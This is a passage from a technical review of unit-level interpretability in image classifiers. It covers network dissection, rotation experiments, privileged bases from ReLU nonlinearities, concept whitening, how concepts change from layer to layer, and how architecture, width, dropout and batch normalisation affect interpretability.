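| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0.06 |

The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ increased, as one would expect if the matches come from the units themselves and weaken as other units are mixed in.

Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. Interpretability dropped significantly in both networks, so the original result wasn't due to one unlucky rotation. The drop was larger for Places365, which they attribute to that network starting with more interpretable units.

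These counts depend on Broden, and some rotated directions could match concepts that Broden doesn't include. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* provides a check that needs no concept labels, using the random mixtures of units mentioned earlier. Each mixture was one coordinate of a rotated layer, and removing it lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did. The units therefore also differ from random directions in how much particular classes depend on them, although the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

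### Why the rotation costs no accuracy

The rotated layer contains exactly the same information as the original. If $g$ is the rest of the network, the original network computes $g(f(x))$. Because the transposed matrix $Q^T$ reverses the rotation, one can define a new second half, $g'(r) = g(Q^T r)$, for which

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The new network gives the same answer as the old one for every image.

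This shows that a suitable second half exists, but not that training would produce it. To test whether it would, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on Places365 and froze its layers up to pool5, the pooled version of conv5. They reset and retrained the three fully connected layers that follow, once with pool5 unchanged and once with it randomly rotated. The first of these layers computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can undo the rotation by adjusting its weights.

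| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained, pool5 unchanged | 51.9% |
| Retrained, pool5 rotated | 51.7% |

The later layers learned almost equally well from the rotated values.

### Why random mixes looked just as meaningful

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations, about ten for each direction. A direction can look consistent in those images and still have a low IoU with every concept, because IoU is measured over the whole dataset.

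The mix of units mentioned earlier, whose top images all seem to show heads, is such a case. It comes from Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best direction from a random rotation. For most of the concepts, the single unit had both the higher IoU and the more consistent top images. For "head", only the IoU showed that the single unit was the better match.

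Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis covers a particular subset of images and doesn't explain a direction's behaviour on the rest. So the two findings are compatible. People can find a theme in the top images of many random directions, even though those directions are much worse than units at marking where a concept appears.

### Better directions than the units

The experiment shows that units match concepts better than typical directions do, but it leaves open whether some other directions match better still. Each axis of a random rotation mixes all 256 units. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, and even the largest is usually only about 0.18.

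If the best direction for "window" were an equal mix of five units, a random direction would almost certainly be far from it, because a random direction in 256 dimensions is usually within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given direction. Trying ten random rotations doesn't help much, because a rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 independent angles.

Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for a better rotation without using concept labels. They reasoned that an image patch showing a car doesn't also show a plane or the sky, so only a few concepts should be active at any one position. Their method looks for perpendicular axes, each with its own threshold, such that few axes exceed their thresholds at each position. They used Broden only afterwards, to name the axes.

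On the last layer of several well-known networks, the learned axes scored higher than the units on two measures adapted from earlier work, including network dissection's count of unique concepts. At least some rotations therefore improve on the units, which rules out the strongest version of the idea that training aligns concepts with units, in which the units are the best possible axes.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It compares 100 random units with 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. An automated rater scored how clearly four generated images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The units scored 2.24, and the learned features scored substantially higher. Like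 the 2013 study, however, this test only measures whether a few selected images have something in common.

### What makes the units' axes special

A layer's units would have no special status if the network only computed weighted sums, because the next layer could undo any rotation. But most layers also apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately. In the networks here, this is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. Researchers use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that a network's design singles out in this way.

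A rotation before the ReLU does matter, as a small example shows. Suppose two units have the values (3, −3) for one image and (1, −1) for another. The ReLU turns these into (3, 0) and (1, 0), so the next layer still receives different inputs for the two images. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first, as in the example with lamps and beds, changes the values to (0, −4.2) and (0, −1.4). The ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), which removes the difference between the images.

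Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Working through the network layer by layer, they rotated a layer's values before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Accuracy fell significantly, about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. In the AlexNet check, the rotation came after the nonlinearity, where the next layer could undo it.

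Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes are compatible with each nonlinearity $\sigma$. They looked for every invertible matrix $A$ for which there is another invertible matrix $B$ with

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x)$$

for all $x$. In other words, applying $A$ before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying $B$ after it. For the ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Neither operation mixes units. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies, so no axes stand out.

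If the nonlinearity makes units interpretable, units should lose their advantage in layers without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three newer networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block of layers. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without this ReLU, and the third was ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022 that also lacks it.

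| Network | ReLU on the block's output | Share of interpretable units as the rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | no | rises |

The two versions of ResNet-50 provide the best evidence, because they have nearly the same design. The modified version still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, so failed training doesn't explain its lack of special axes. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer units that matched a concept before rotation.

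The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, since the theory predicts no change. A few units with very large values may dominate many of the mixes, which would then all match the same few concepts. This would increase the share of interpretable units without making the layer more informative.

The 2017 result therefore may not hold for every layer of every network. Brown and colleagues point out that the residual stream, the main pathway of a transformer, has no obvious operation that acts on each unit separately.

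### From special axes to single concepts

A nonlinearity makes the units' axes different from other axes, but this alone doesn't explain why training would place concepts on them.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, provides causal evidence that activity moves towards these axes. He designed nonlinearities that act along directions other than the units and used them in small networks that compress and reconstruct images. He then swept a cone through the space and counted how many images' activation vectors fell inside it at each angle. After training, the vectors clustered around the new directions and not around the units, whereas they had shown no such clustering before training.

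This suggests that units usually seem special only because most nonlinearities act on units. But the networks were small, and the main test measures clustering, which doesn't require each cluster to match a concept. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) also notes that Bird did not compare these nonlinearities with ones that treat all directions alike.

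Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that under certain conditions, each unit of an optimally trained network represents exactly one of the independent factors behind the data. The conditions include non-negative activations, a layer with exactly as many units as factors, and training that favours small activations.

A simplified example shows how these conditions discourage mixing. Suppose two independent factors, $a$ and $b$, each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, so they are never negative and usually small. A unit with variance 1 could represent $a$ alone or the mix $(a+b)/\sqrt2$.

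| Unit represents | Mean | Variance | Average squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ | 1.41 | 1 | 3 |

The mix has the same variance as the unmixed unit but 50% more squared activation, so a preference for small activations favours the unmixed unit. The other mix, $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, is sometimes negative, which violates the condition that activations be nonnegative.

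In simulations, networks with a ReLU on the output slowly converged to one factor per unit, and penalising large weights sped this up. Networks without the ReLU recovered the same factors but left them mixed across units. This fits the finding that the modified ResNet-50 has no special axes.

The proof probably doesn't apply directly to a layer like conv5, which has 256 units, because photographs vary in far more than 256 ways. Zhou and Klindt show that when there are fewer units than factors, the optimal network generally distorts the factors instead of representing each one separately. Many concepts in real networks could therefore still be spread over several units.

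### Whether different networks share the same axes

If training aligned concepts with units, and there were only one good way to do so, separately trained networks should have the same units in a different order. Brown and colleagues tested this by finding the best one-to-one pairing between the units of two networks and measuring how strongly the paired units correlate. The correlation was far from perfect and barely changed when they made the layers up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest networks, the correlation was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones.

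*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gives more support to the idea that different networks share axes. It uses partial rotations to test whether units from different networks match better than rotated ones, and finds above-chance alignment across a range of architectures and training data. The two results are compatible, because units can match better than random directions and still be far from identical.

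Godfrey and colleagues found a similar middle ground by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy at most layers dropped by less than 10 percentage points. When it could also mix units, accuracy barely dropped. Much of the difference between two networks is therefore in the order and scale of their units, but some is in how they divide information among those units.

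### Training the axes to match concepts

Instead of hoping that training aligns units with concepts, researchers can build the alignment into the network. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced a normalisation step in a trained network with a module that does two things:

1. It whitens the layer's values, which means that it centres them, gives each axis a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between axes.
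2. It rotates the result so that example images of each chosen concept have high values on that concept's axis.

Whitened values stay whitened under any rotation, so the second step can use the rotation that best fits the concepts. The example images came from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Training alternated between learning the usual classification task and adjusting the rotation.

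After one further pass through the training data, accuracy on Places365 was nearly unchanged.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Chen and colleagues then tested how well each axis separated images of its concept from images of other concepts. Across 14 concepts, the trained axes generally did better than the best single unit of an ordinary network, which is unsurprising because those units weren't trained to match the concepts. The trained axes also generally did better than directions fitted to each concept in an ordinary network after training, which is a more demanding comparison.

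Whitening also made different concepts easier to distinguish. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the similarity between images of different concepts was on average 94% of the similarity between images of the same concept. Concept whitening reduced this figure to 35%. Training the ordinary network to classify the concepts as a side task reduced it only to 85%, so concept labels alone do not explain the improvement.

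But assigning a concept to an axis does not guarantee that the layer can represent the concept. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer of a ResNet-18, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. With the module in the 16th layer, the top images showed airplanes.

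## Which concepts appear at which layer

The two "airplane" axes fit the pattern from 2014, when crowd workers found mostly colours and textures in the early layers and more objects and scenes in the later ones.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

The most detailed counts come from Zhou and colleagues, who used human-written descriptions of the units in the scene-trained AlexNet. They sorted the units by what the accepted descriptions referred to.

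| Type of description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No accepted description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

The layers differ in size, so shares are easier to compare than counts. Object units make up 2% of conv1, 9% of conv2, 28% of conv3, 33% of conv4 and 45% of conv5. Colour units fall from 38% of conv1 to 5% of conv5. Texture units stay between 17% and 21% up to conv4, then drop to 9% in conv5.

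The types of concept overlap a great deal across layers. In AlexNet, part units do not appear before object units. They first appear in conv3, which already has eight times as many object units as part units.

Broden's "object" category is also broad. It includes grass, sky and trees, which a unit can detect by colour and texture alone. Many of the object units in early layers probably work this way. For example, both people and the automatic method labelled one conv2 unit "sky". The two object units in conv1 receive input from only 11×11 pixels at a time, so they can hardly recognise whole objects.

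### The automatic counts

The group's website lists the automatic labels of some layers, on pages named after their totals:

- MIT CSAIL's *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers conv1 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet;
- *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers conv3 of an AlexNet trained on Places;
- *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places.

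The method labels far fewer units than people do. In conv3 it labels 26% of the units, while 64% have an accepted human description. In conv5 the figures are 40% and 76%. These gaps are large enough to matter even though the automatic counts seem to come from a different training run of the same design.

The concepts still change in the same direction. Of the 13 labelled units in conv1, six match colours, six match textures and one matches "sky". In conv3, nine units match "grass" and seven match "tree". Conv5 has fewer units for grass and trees, but four for roads and one that matches "car" with an IoU of 0.19. Deeper layers don't match every concept better, though. The highest IoU for "grass" rises from 0.08 in conv3 to 0.13 in conv5, while the highest for "tree" falls from 0.09 to 0.06.

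Bau and colleagues report that automatic labelling of conv5 in a Places network found many objects and textures, some scenes, parts and materials, and only one colour. People found 12 colour units in that layer. Much of this gap is probably due to the limit on how high the IoU can be for common colours.

### VGG-16 and deeper networks

For the VGG-16 trained on Places365, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that units matched in 2020, using masks from the segmentation model.

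| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of object concepts peaks in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, and the number of part concepts peaks two layers earlier. The evidence for the earlier peak in parts is thin because the difference is only three concepts. Each unit also gets only its best label, so a tiny change in score can switch a unit that fits "head" and "person" about equally well between parts and objects. The increase in objects from 28 to 51 is much more convincing. The 2020 vocabulary has no scenes or textures, so these counts can't show where those appear.

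Zhou and colleagues compared layers within AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places365. In all four networks, the later layers had more object and scene detectors.

In most of these designs the later layers also have more units, which by itself raises the number of different concepts, but unit count can't be the whole explanation. AlexNet's conv5 covers 64 concepts with 256 units, while conv3 covers only 38 with 384. In VGG-16, conv5_1 and conv5_3 both have 512 units.

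### Larger fields and more steps

Zhou and colleagues attribute the progression to each layer combining patterns that the previous one has found, which lets deeper layers represent more complex things. The review *Deep learning for computational biology* describes the usual sequence, in which units in the second layer combine edges into corners and angles, later units respond to parts such as noses and eyes, and the last ones respond to whole faces or cars.

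In deeper layers, a unit's receptive field is larger, and more processing steps separate the unit from the pixels. The extra steps matter even for a small pattern, such as a vertical edge.

Suppose a first-layer filter gives $e = 5$ where the image is dark on the left and bright on the right, and $e = -5$ where it is the other way round. On a plain area it gives 0. After the ReLU, the unit responds to only one of the two edges. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it raises all three values equally. But a second-layer unit can add the outputs of two opposite filters:

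$$\max(0, e) + \max(0, -e) = |e|$$

This unit responds to the edge whichever side is darker. Recognising a car requires many combinations like this, because a car can be lighter or darker than the road and can face either way. Even a filter as large as the whole photograph could not recognise cars on its own, because it could only compare the image with one fixed template.

This explains why deeper layers *can* represent objects, but the counts could also rise for reasons mostly unrelated to what the units respond to.

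### Coarser activation maps

Deeper layers could get more object labels without responding to anything more complex, because their activation maps are coarser. AlexNet's maps shrink from 55×55 positions in conv1 to 13×13 in conv5. On a fine map, a unit that responds to object outlines would mark thin lines, partly outside the object. On a coarse map, those lines would blur into a region that may fill the object and match its mask much better.

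Several results count against this:

- **Layers with equally coarse maps still differ.** In AlexNet, conv3 and conv5 both have 13×13 maps, but conv5 covers many more concepts. In VGG-16, conv5_1 and conv5_3 both have 14×14 maps, but conv5_3 matches almost twice as many objects. What does change between these two layers is the theoretical receptive field, which grows from 132 to 196 pixels across, and the number of processing steps.
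- **People see the same trend.** The human descriptions of AlexNet's units don't depend on how well a mask fits an object, yet the share of object units rises from layer to layer.
- **Coarse maps alone don't produce object labels.** In the untrained networks that La Rosa and colleagues examined, most labels were colours.

Image generators provide another check, because their maps become finer from layer to layer. Bau and colleagues dissected a generator of kitchen images whose first layers have 4×4 maps. A middle layer with 16×16 maps matched the most objects and parts, with 19 units for objects and 41 for parts. If coarse maps were enough, the peak should have come earlier. But a generator works very differently from a classifier, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison within VGG-16.

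### Patterns that Broden has no name for

Broden has few concepts for edges and simple shapes. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that its colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units in the lowest layer, conv1. Few concepts appear in conv1 partly because of Broden's vocabulary, so comparing the total number of concepts in early and late layers is biased against the early ones.

The missing names don't explain the rise in object units, because the method tests every layer against the same objects. A conv1 unit that outlined beds well would be named "bed".

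A unit that responds to an unnamed pattern may also get the wrong kind of label. In several of the examples that Bau and colleagues show, people disagreed with the method's label.

| Network and layer | Human description | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, conv1 | blue | sky (object) |
| Places, conv1 | green | veined (texture) |
| ImageNet, conv3 | orange | food (material) |
| Places, conv4 | horizontal lines | crosswalk (part) |
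| Places, conv4 | windows | chequered (texture) |

Labelling a unit "sky" when it responds to blue, or "crosswalk" when it responds to horizontal lines, probably makes the unit look more sophisticated than it is. Errors like these add objects and parts to the early and middle layers, so the progression across layers looks weaker than it is. Labelling a window unit "chequered" has the opposite effect, because it counts an object unit as a texture unit. If this happens more often in the middle layers than in the last ones, objects will seem to appear later than they do. The displayed examples are too few to show which kind of error is more common.

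The counts based on human labels avoid Broden's gaps, but people have biases too. Someone who sees a set of green, grainy patches may well write "grass", even if the unit would respond just as strongly to a green carpet.

Brain recordings can be used to check the order in which concepts appear across layers without naming the concepts. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance* cites earlier work that used VGG-16's layers to predict brain activity. The early layers best predicted activity in V1, a visual area with many cells that prefer edges of a particular orientation. The late layers best predicted activity in the lateral occipital area, which responds selectively to objects. This supports the same order and suggests that early layers carry edge information that Broden misses. But it compares whole layers with brain areas, so it provides little evidence about individual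 units.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and every layer can combine information from all of them, so even a unit in the first layer can in principle use the whole image. This makes it possible to separate the size of the receptive field from the number of processing steps. If small receptive fields were the only reason that convolutional networks start with colours, transformers would not need to start with them too.

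In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled units in four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 units. One was trained on labelled images, one on images with captions, and two (DINOv2 and MAE) on images alone. The researchers used CLIP-Dissect, which matches the images a unit responds to with words from a list, here 20,000 common English words. The method needs no masks, so a unit's label doesn't depend on how closely its coarse map fits an object's outline.

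In the transformers, concepts appeared in much the same order as in convolutional networks. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of every transformer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. A ResNet-50 labelled the same way showed a similar progression, with more textures in its middle layers.

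The number of different concepts also roughly doubled, from fewer than 100 in the early layers. Many units in the early layers shared a label. In the transformer trained on labelled images, 19 first-layer units were labelled "green". Since all layers have the same number of units, the increase can't come from wider layers. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 units in each. This makes the layers easier to compare, but it hides any difference in how many units can be labelled.

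The longer word list also shows that Broden lacks concepts found in late layers as well as early ones. In the late layers of the transformer trained on captions, about a quarter of the labelled units matched activities such as golf and fishing, which Broden has no category for.

Any word list can miss simple patterns, so Dorszewski and colleagues also measured how complex the images were. For each unit, they took the five images that activated it most and scored them with a network trained on people's ratings of visual complexity. The average complexity score rose steadily from layer to layer in three of the transformers. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again in the last layer. The number of concepts in DINOv2 also fell slightly through the early layers, then rose sharply at the end.

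These results suggest that the number of processing steps matters more than a built-in limit on how much of the image can affect a unit. They don't rule out a role for small receptive fields, because a transformer's early layers can learn to use mostly nearby patches. Dorszewski and colleagues did not measure how much of the image those layers use.

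## Architecture, width, dropout and batch normalisation

Later layers match more objects than earlier ones, so networks with more layers might match more objects too. Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several architectures trained on the same images. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which ranked between ResNet and VGG.

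### How much the size of the layer explains

| Network | Layers with weights | Units in the last convolutional layer | Rank by unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 512 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 4 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 5 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable, though they note that the layers also differ in structure. But sorting these five networks by depth gives the same order as sorting them by the size of the last layer. That order agrees with the ranking on eight of the ten pairs, so the ranking can't be used to separate the effect of depth from that of having more units to count.

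Zhou and colleagues find that VGG has the most unique detectors per unit. AlexNet has half as many units as VGG, so VGG's higher ratio means that it covers more than twice as many concepts. VGG also covers more concepts than GoogLeNet, which has twice as many units as VGG, so layer size can't explain either result.

The comparison with GoogLeNet may depend on the choice of layer, though. Bau and colleagues' website shows two well-matched units per network for each of five concepts. Nine of VGG's ten units come from its last convolutional layer, but seven of GoogLeNet's ten come from an earlier module, which a count of its last layer leaves out.

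Slides by Zhou and colleagues give the counts for objects in AlexNet and ResNet, which allow a closer look at the effect of size.

| Training set | Network | Units that match an object | Share of the layer | Different objects | Different objects per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | AlexNet | 81 | 32% | 40 | 16 |
| Places | ResNet | 774 | 38% | 84 | 4 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 49 | 19% | 21 | 8 |
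| ImageNet | ResNet | 858 | 42% | 75 | 4 |

ResNet covers more objects in total than AlexNet but fewer per unit. The share of units that match any object is a fairer comparison, because adding more units of the same kind doesn't change it. By this measure ResNet leads by 23 percentage points on ImageNet but only 6 on Places.

One can also estimate how many objects ResNet would cover with a last layer as small as AlexNet's by keeping a random eighth of its 2,048 units, or 256. An object with $n$ units then loses all of them with a probability of about $(7/8)^n$. The expected number of remaining objects is highest if every object has the same number of units, about nine each in the Places network. About 59 of the 84 objects would then remain, compared with AlexNet's 40. If half of the 774 units belonged to just ten objects, about 47 would remain.

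Layer size therefore accounts for at least 25 of the 44 objects by which ResNet leads among the Places networks, and at least 16 of the 54 among the ImageNet networks. The architecture itself could account for a much larger share of the ImageNet lead.

### Making AlexNet wider

Architectures differ in many ways at once, so to study width more directly, Bau and colleagues increased the number of conv5 units in an AlexNet from 256 to 768 and trained it on Places365. It was 0.5% less accurate than the standard network, but its conv5 layer covered many more concepts. Zhou and colleagues then also tripled the number of units in conv2, conv3 and conv4. This network was about 0.5% more accurate than the standard one, and the number of concepts rose in the earlier layers as well as in conv5.

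Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that additional concepts may not help it classify scenes.

The number of different concepts levels off whenever the supply of concepts is limited. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely concepts, a layer with 768 units would cover about 98 of them. The plateau is therefore evidence of a limit but doesn't identify the cause, which could also be the limited number of concepts in Broden that a unit can match.

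A ResNet trained on the same scenes could help to show what limits the number of concepts AlexNet covers, because its last layer also has 2,048 units. If it covered many more concepts than the 2,048-unit AlexNet, neither Broden nor the task could be limiting AlexNet. Bau and colleagues don't report how many concepts that AlexNet covers.

The width experiment also has a confound, because the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers at the same time. In the standard network, two of these layers combine the values from conv5 before a third computes the class scores. The widened network instead averages each activation map into a single number and computes the score of class $c$ as

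$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar{A}_k$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ is the average activation of unit $k$, and the weights $w_{c,k}$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. No later layer can combine the units in more complicated ways, so each unit has to provide evidence for or against classes on its own. This may favour units that respond to a single concept.

The number of concepts in conv5 rose a lot when the layer was widened and the fully connected layers were removed, but hardly at all when only the width increased further. Removing the fully connected layers could therefore explain the whole gain in conv5. Testing this would require a network with 256 conv5 units and no fully connected layers, and that control is missing. The network with several widened layers is better evidence for an effect of width. Both widened networks lack the original fully connected layers, but Zhou and colleagues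 report gains in the earlier convolutional layers only for the network in which those layers were wider.

### Retraining AlexNet with and without dropout

Dropout and batch normalisation are two common training techniques. Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Batch normalisation puts each unit's values on a standard scale. It computes the mean $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of unit $k$ over the images in the current training batch, and then replaces every value $a$ with

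$$\gamma_k\,\frac{a-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta_k$$

where $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned during training.

Bau and colleagues tested dropout and batch normalisation on AlexNets trained on Places205. The standard AlexNet uses dropout in two fully connected layers and has no batch normalisation. They also retrained this standard version three times from new random weights.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on conv5 |
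|---|---|---|
| Three repeats of the standard version | 50.0% | similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| With batch normalisation in every convolutional layer | 50.5% | markedly fewer unique detectors |

The three repeats suggest that the number of detectors doesn't depend much on the random starting weights. This makes it easier to attribute a large change to the training technique, although Bau and colleagues describe only one network without dropout and one with batch normalisation. The repeated networks had similar totals, but their units may have matched different concepts.

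Removing dropout from the later layers reduces the number of object detectors in conv5, but Bau and colleagues don't explain why. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes an AlexNet that dropped half of the conv5 units at each training step, in addition to the usual dropout. This also left conv5 with far fewer interpretable units, and accuracy fell by 2%. Compared with a network without the extra dropout, removing a single conv5 unit did much less damage to the worst-affected class, while removing a conv4 unit did more damage.

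A network can become less dependent on a single bed unit in two ways. It can learn several bed units, or it can spread the information about beds over many units that also respond to other things. Extra bed units would still match "bed", so the drop in interpretable units suggests that the network spread the information out.

Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to encourage networks to copy information across units, but only enough to withstand the share of units dropped in training. They tested this on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with dropout rates between 10% and 30%. The networks lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units exceeded the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in those trained on real labels. This fits their prediction for memorising networks, but the experiment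 didn't test whether the units match concepts.

### Does batch normalisation rotate the axes?

The AlexNet with batch normalisation was the most accurate version but had markedly fewer unique detectors. Bau and colleagues' intuition is that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. This could have the same effect as the random rotations that removed most of the unique detectors from conv5.

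Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and leaves the correlations between units in place, so it doesn't fully whiten activations. Suppose two units have variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With $\gamma_k = 1$ and $\beta_k = 0$, batch normalisation makes both variances 1 but leaves the correlation at 0.8, whereas whitening would reduce it to 0.

The difference matters because only fully whitened values stay whitened under any rotation. Rotating the two batch-normalised units by 45 degrees gives variances of 1.8 and 0.2, which a second round of batch normalisation would change. Batch normalisation therefore depends on the choice of axes, as does the ReLU that usually follows it.

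A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. Batch normalisation removes differences in scale between units, which could make it easier for training to mix them. The effect would have to arise during training, because each unit has its own activation threshold, so rescaling the units of a finished network hardly affects their labels.

ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 are further evidence that batch normalisation does not always destroy interpretability. Both use it throughout, yet they rank first and second. Layer size explains part of their ranking, but not why 42% of the units in the ImageNet-trained ResNet match an object, compared with 19% in AlexNet. The share might be even higher without batch normalisation, but a network that uses it can clearly still have many labelled units.

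Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve rotation, is that batch normalisation encourages units that are useful for several classes. Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and four without. Units in the networks with batch normalisation were much less selective for a single class but carried more information about the classes overall. These networks were also more robust to losing many units. Similarly, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that batch normalisation in AlexNet reduced the damage that removing a single unit did to the worst-affected class. Some units that are useful for several classes could still match a concept, such as "wheel", but others may respond to unrelated things and match nothing well.

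A proper test would train the same architecture several times each without normalisation, with batch normalisation and with full whitening, then repeat this for an architecture such as ResNet. It would compare the share of labelled units as well as the number of concepts. If whitening is the problem, full whitening should reduce both more than batch normalisation does.

One could also search for a rotation that restores the lost concepts. The right rotation should bring back most of the matches if batch normalisation merely rotates the axes, but no rotation will if the network learns different features instead. This test would change the suspected cause directly, as Leavitt and Morcos did when they trained networks to have more or less selective units.

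### Human tests of larger and newer models

All of these comparisons depend on Broden's vocabulary, and most also depend on how many units a layer has. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) avoided both problems in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by measuring how well people can predict the behaviour of individual units. They tested nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included a DenseNet, a vision transformer, standard and widened versions of ResNet-50, and two models trained on 400 million captioned images.

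Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images activated it more. About 30 people judged each unit. The researchers randomly selected 84 units per model, mostly from throughout the network rather than just the last layer.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly below GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Neither widening ResNet-50 nor training on 400 million images made much difference. GoogLeNet comes second to last when models are ranked by unique detectors, so that ranking does not match how easily people understand a typical unit.

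The 80% also overstates how well people understand the units, because the two new images were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two ResNets with slightly less extreme images, taken from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the explanations were synthetic images instead of photographs.

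In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another problem with this test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they could still rule out the image that resembled the least activating examples. They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

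In the 2023 test, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues put the ResNet 23 points above its new chance baseline and the transformer 27 points above its own, which reverses their order. But the ResNet's higher baseline leaves it less room for improvement. As a share of the possible improvement, the ResNet scores (83 − 60.0)/(100 − 60.0), or 58%, and the transformer (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6), or 57%. The order of the two models thus depends on how one corrects for the baseline, and neither model gains a large advantage from the correction.

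### Automatic scores for 835 models

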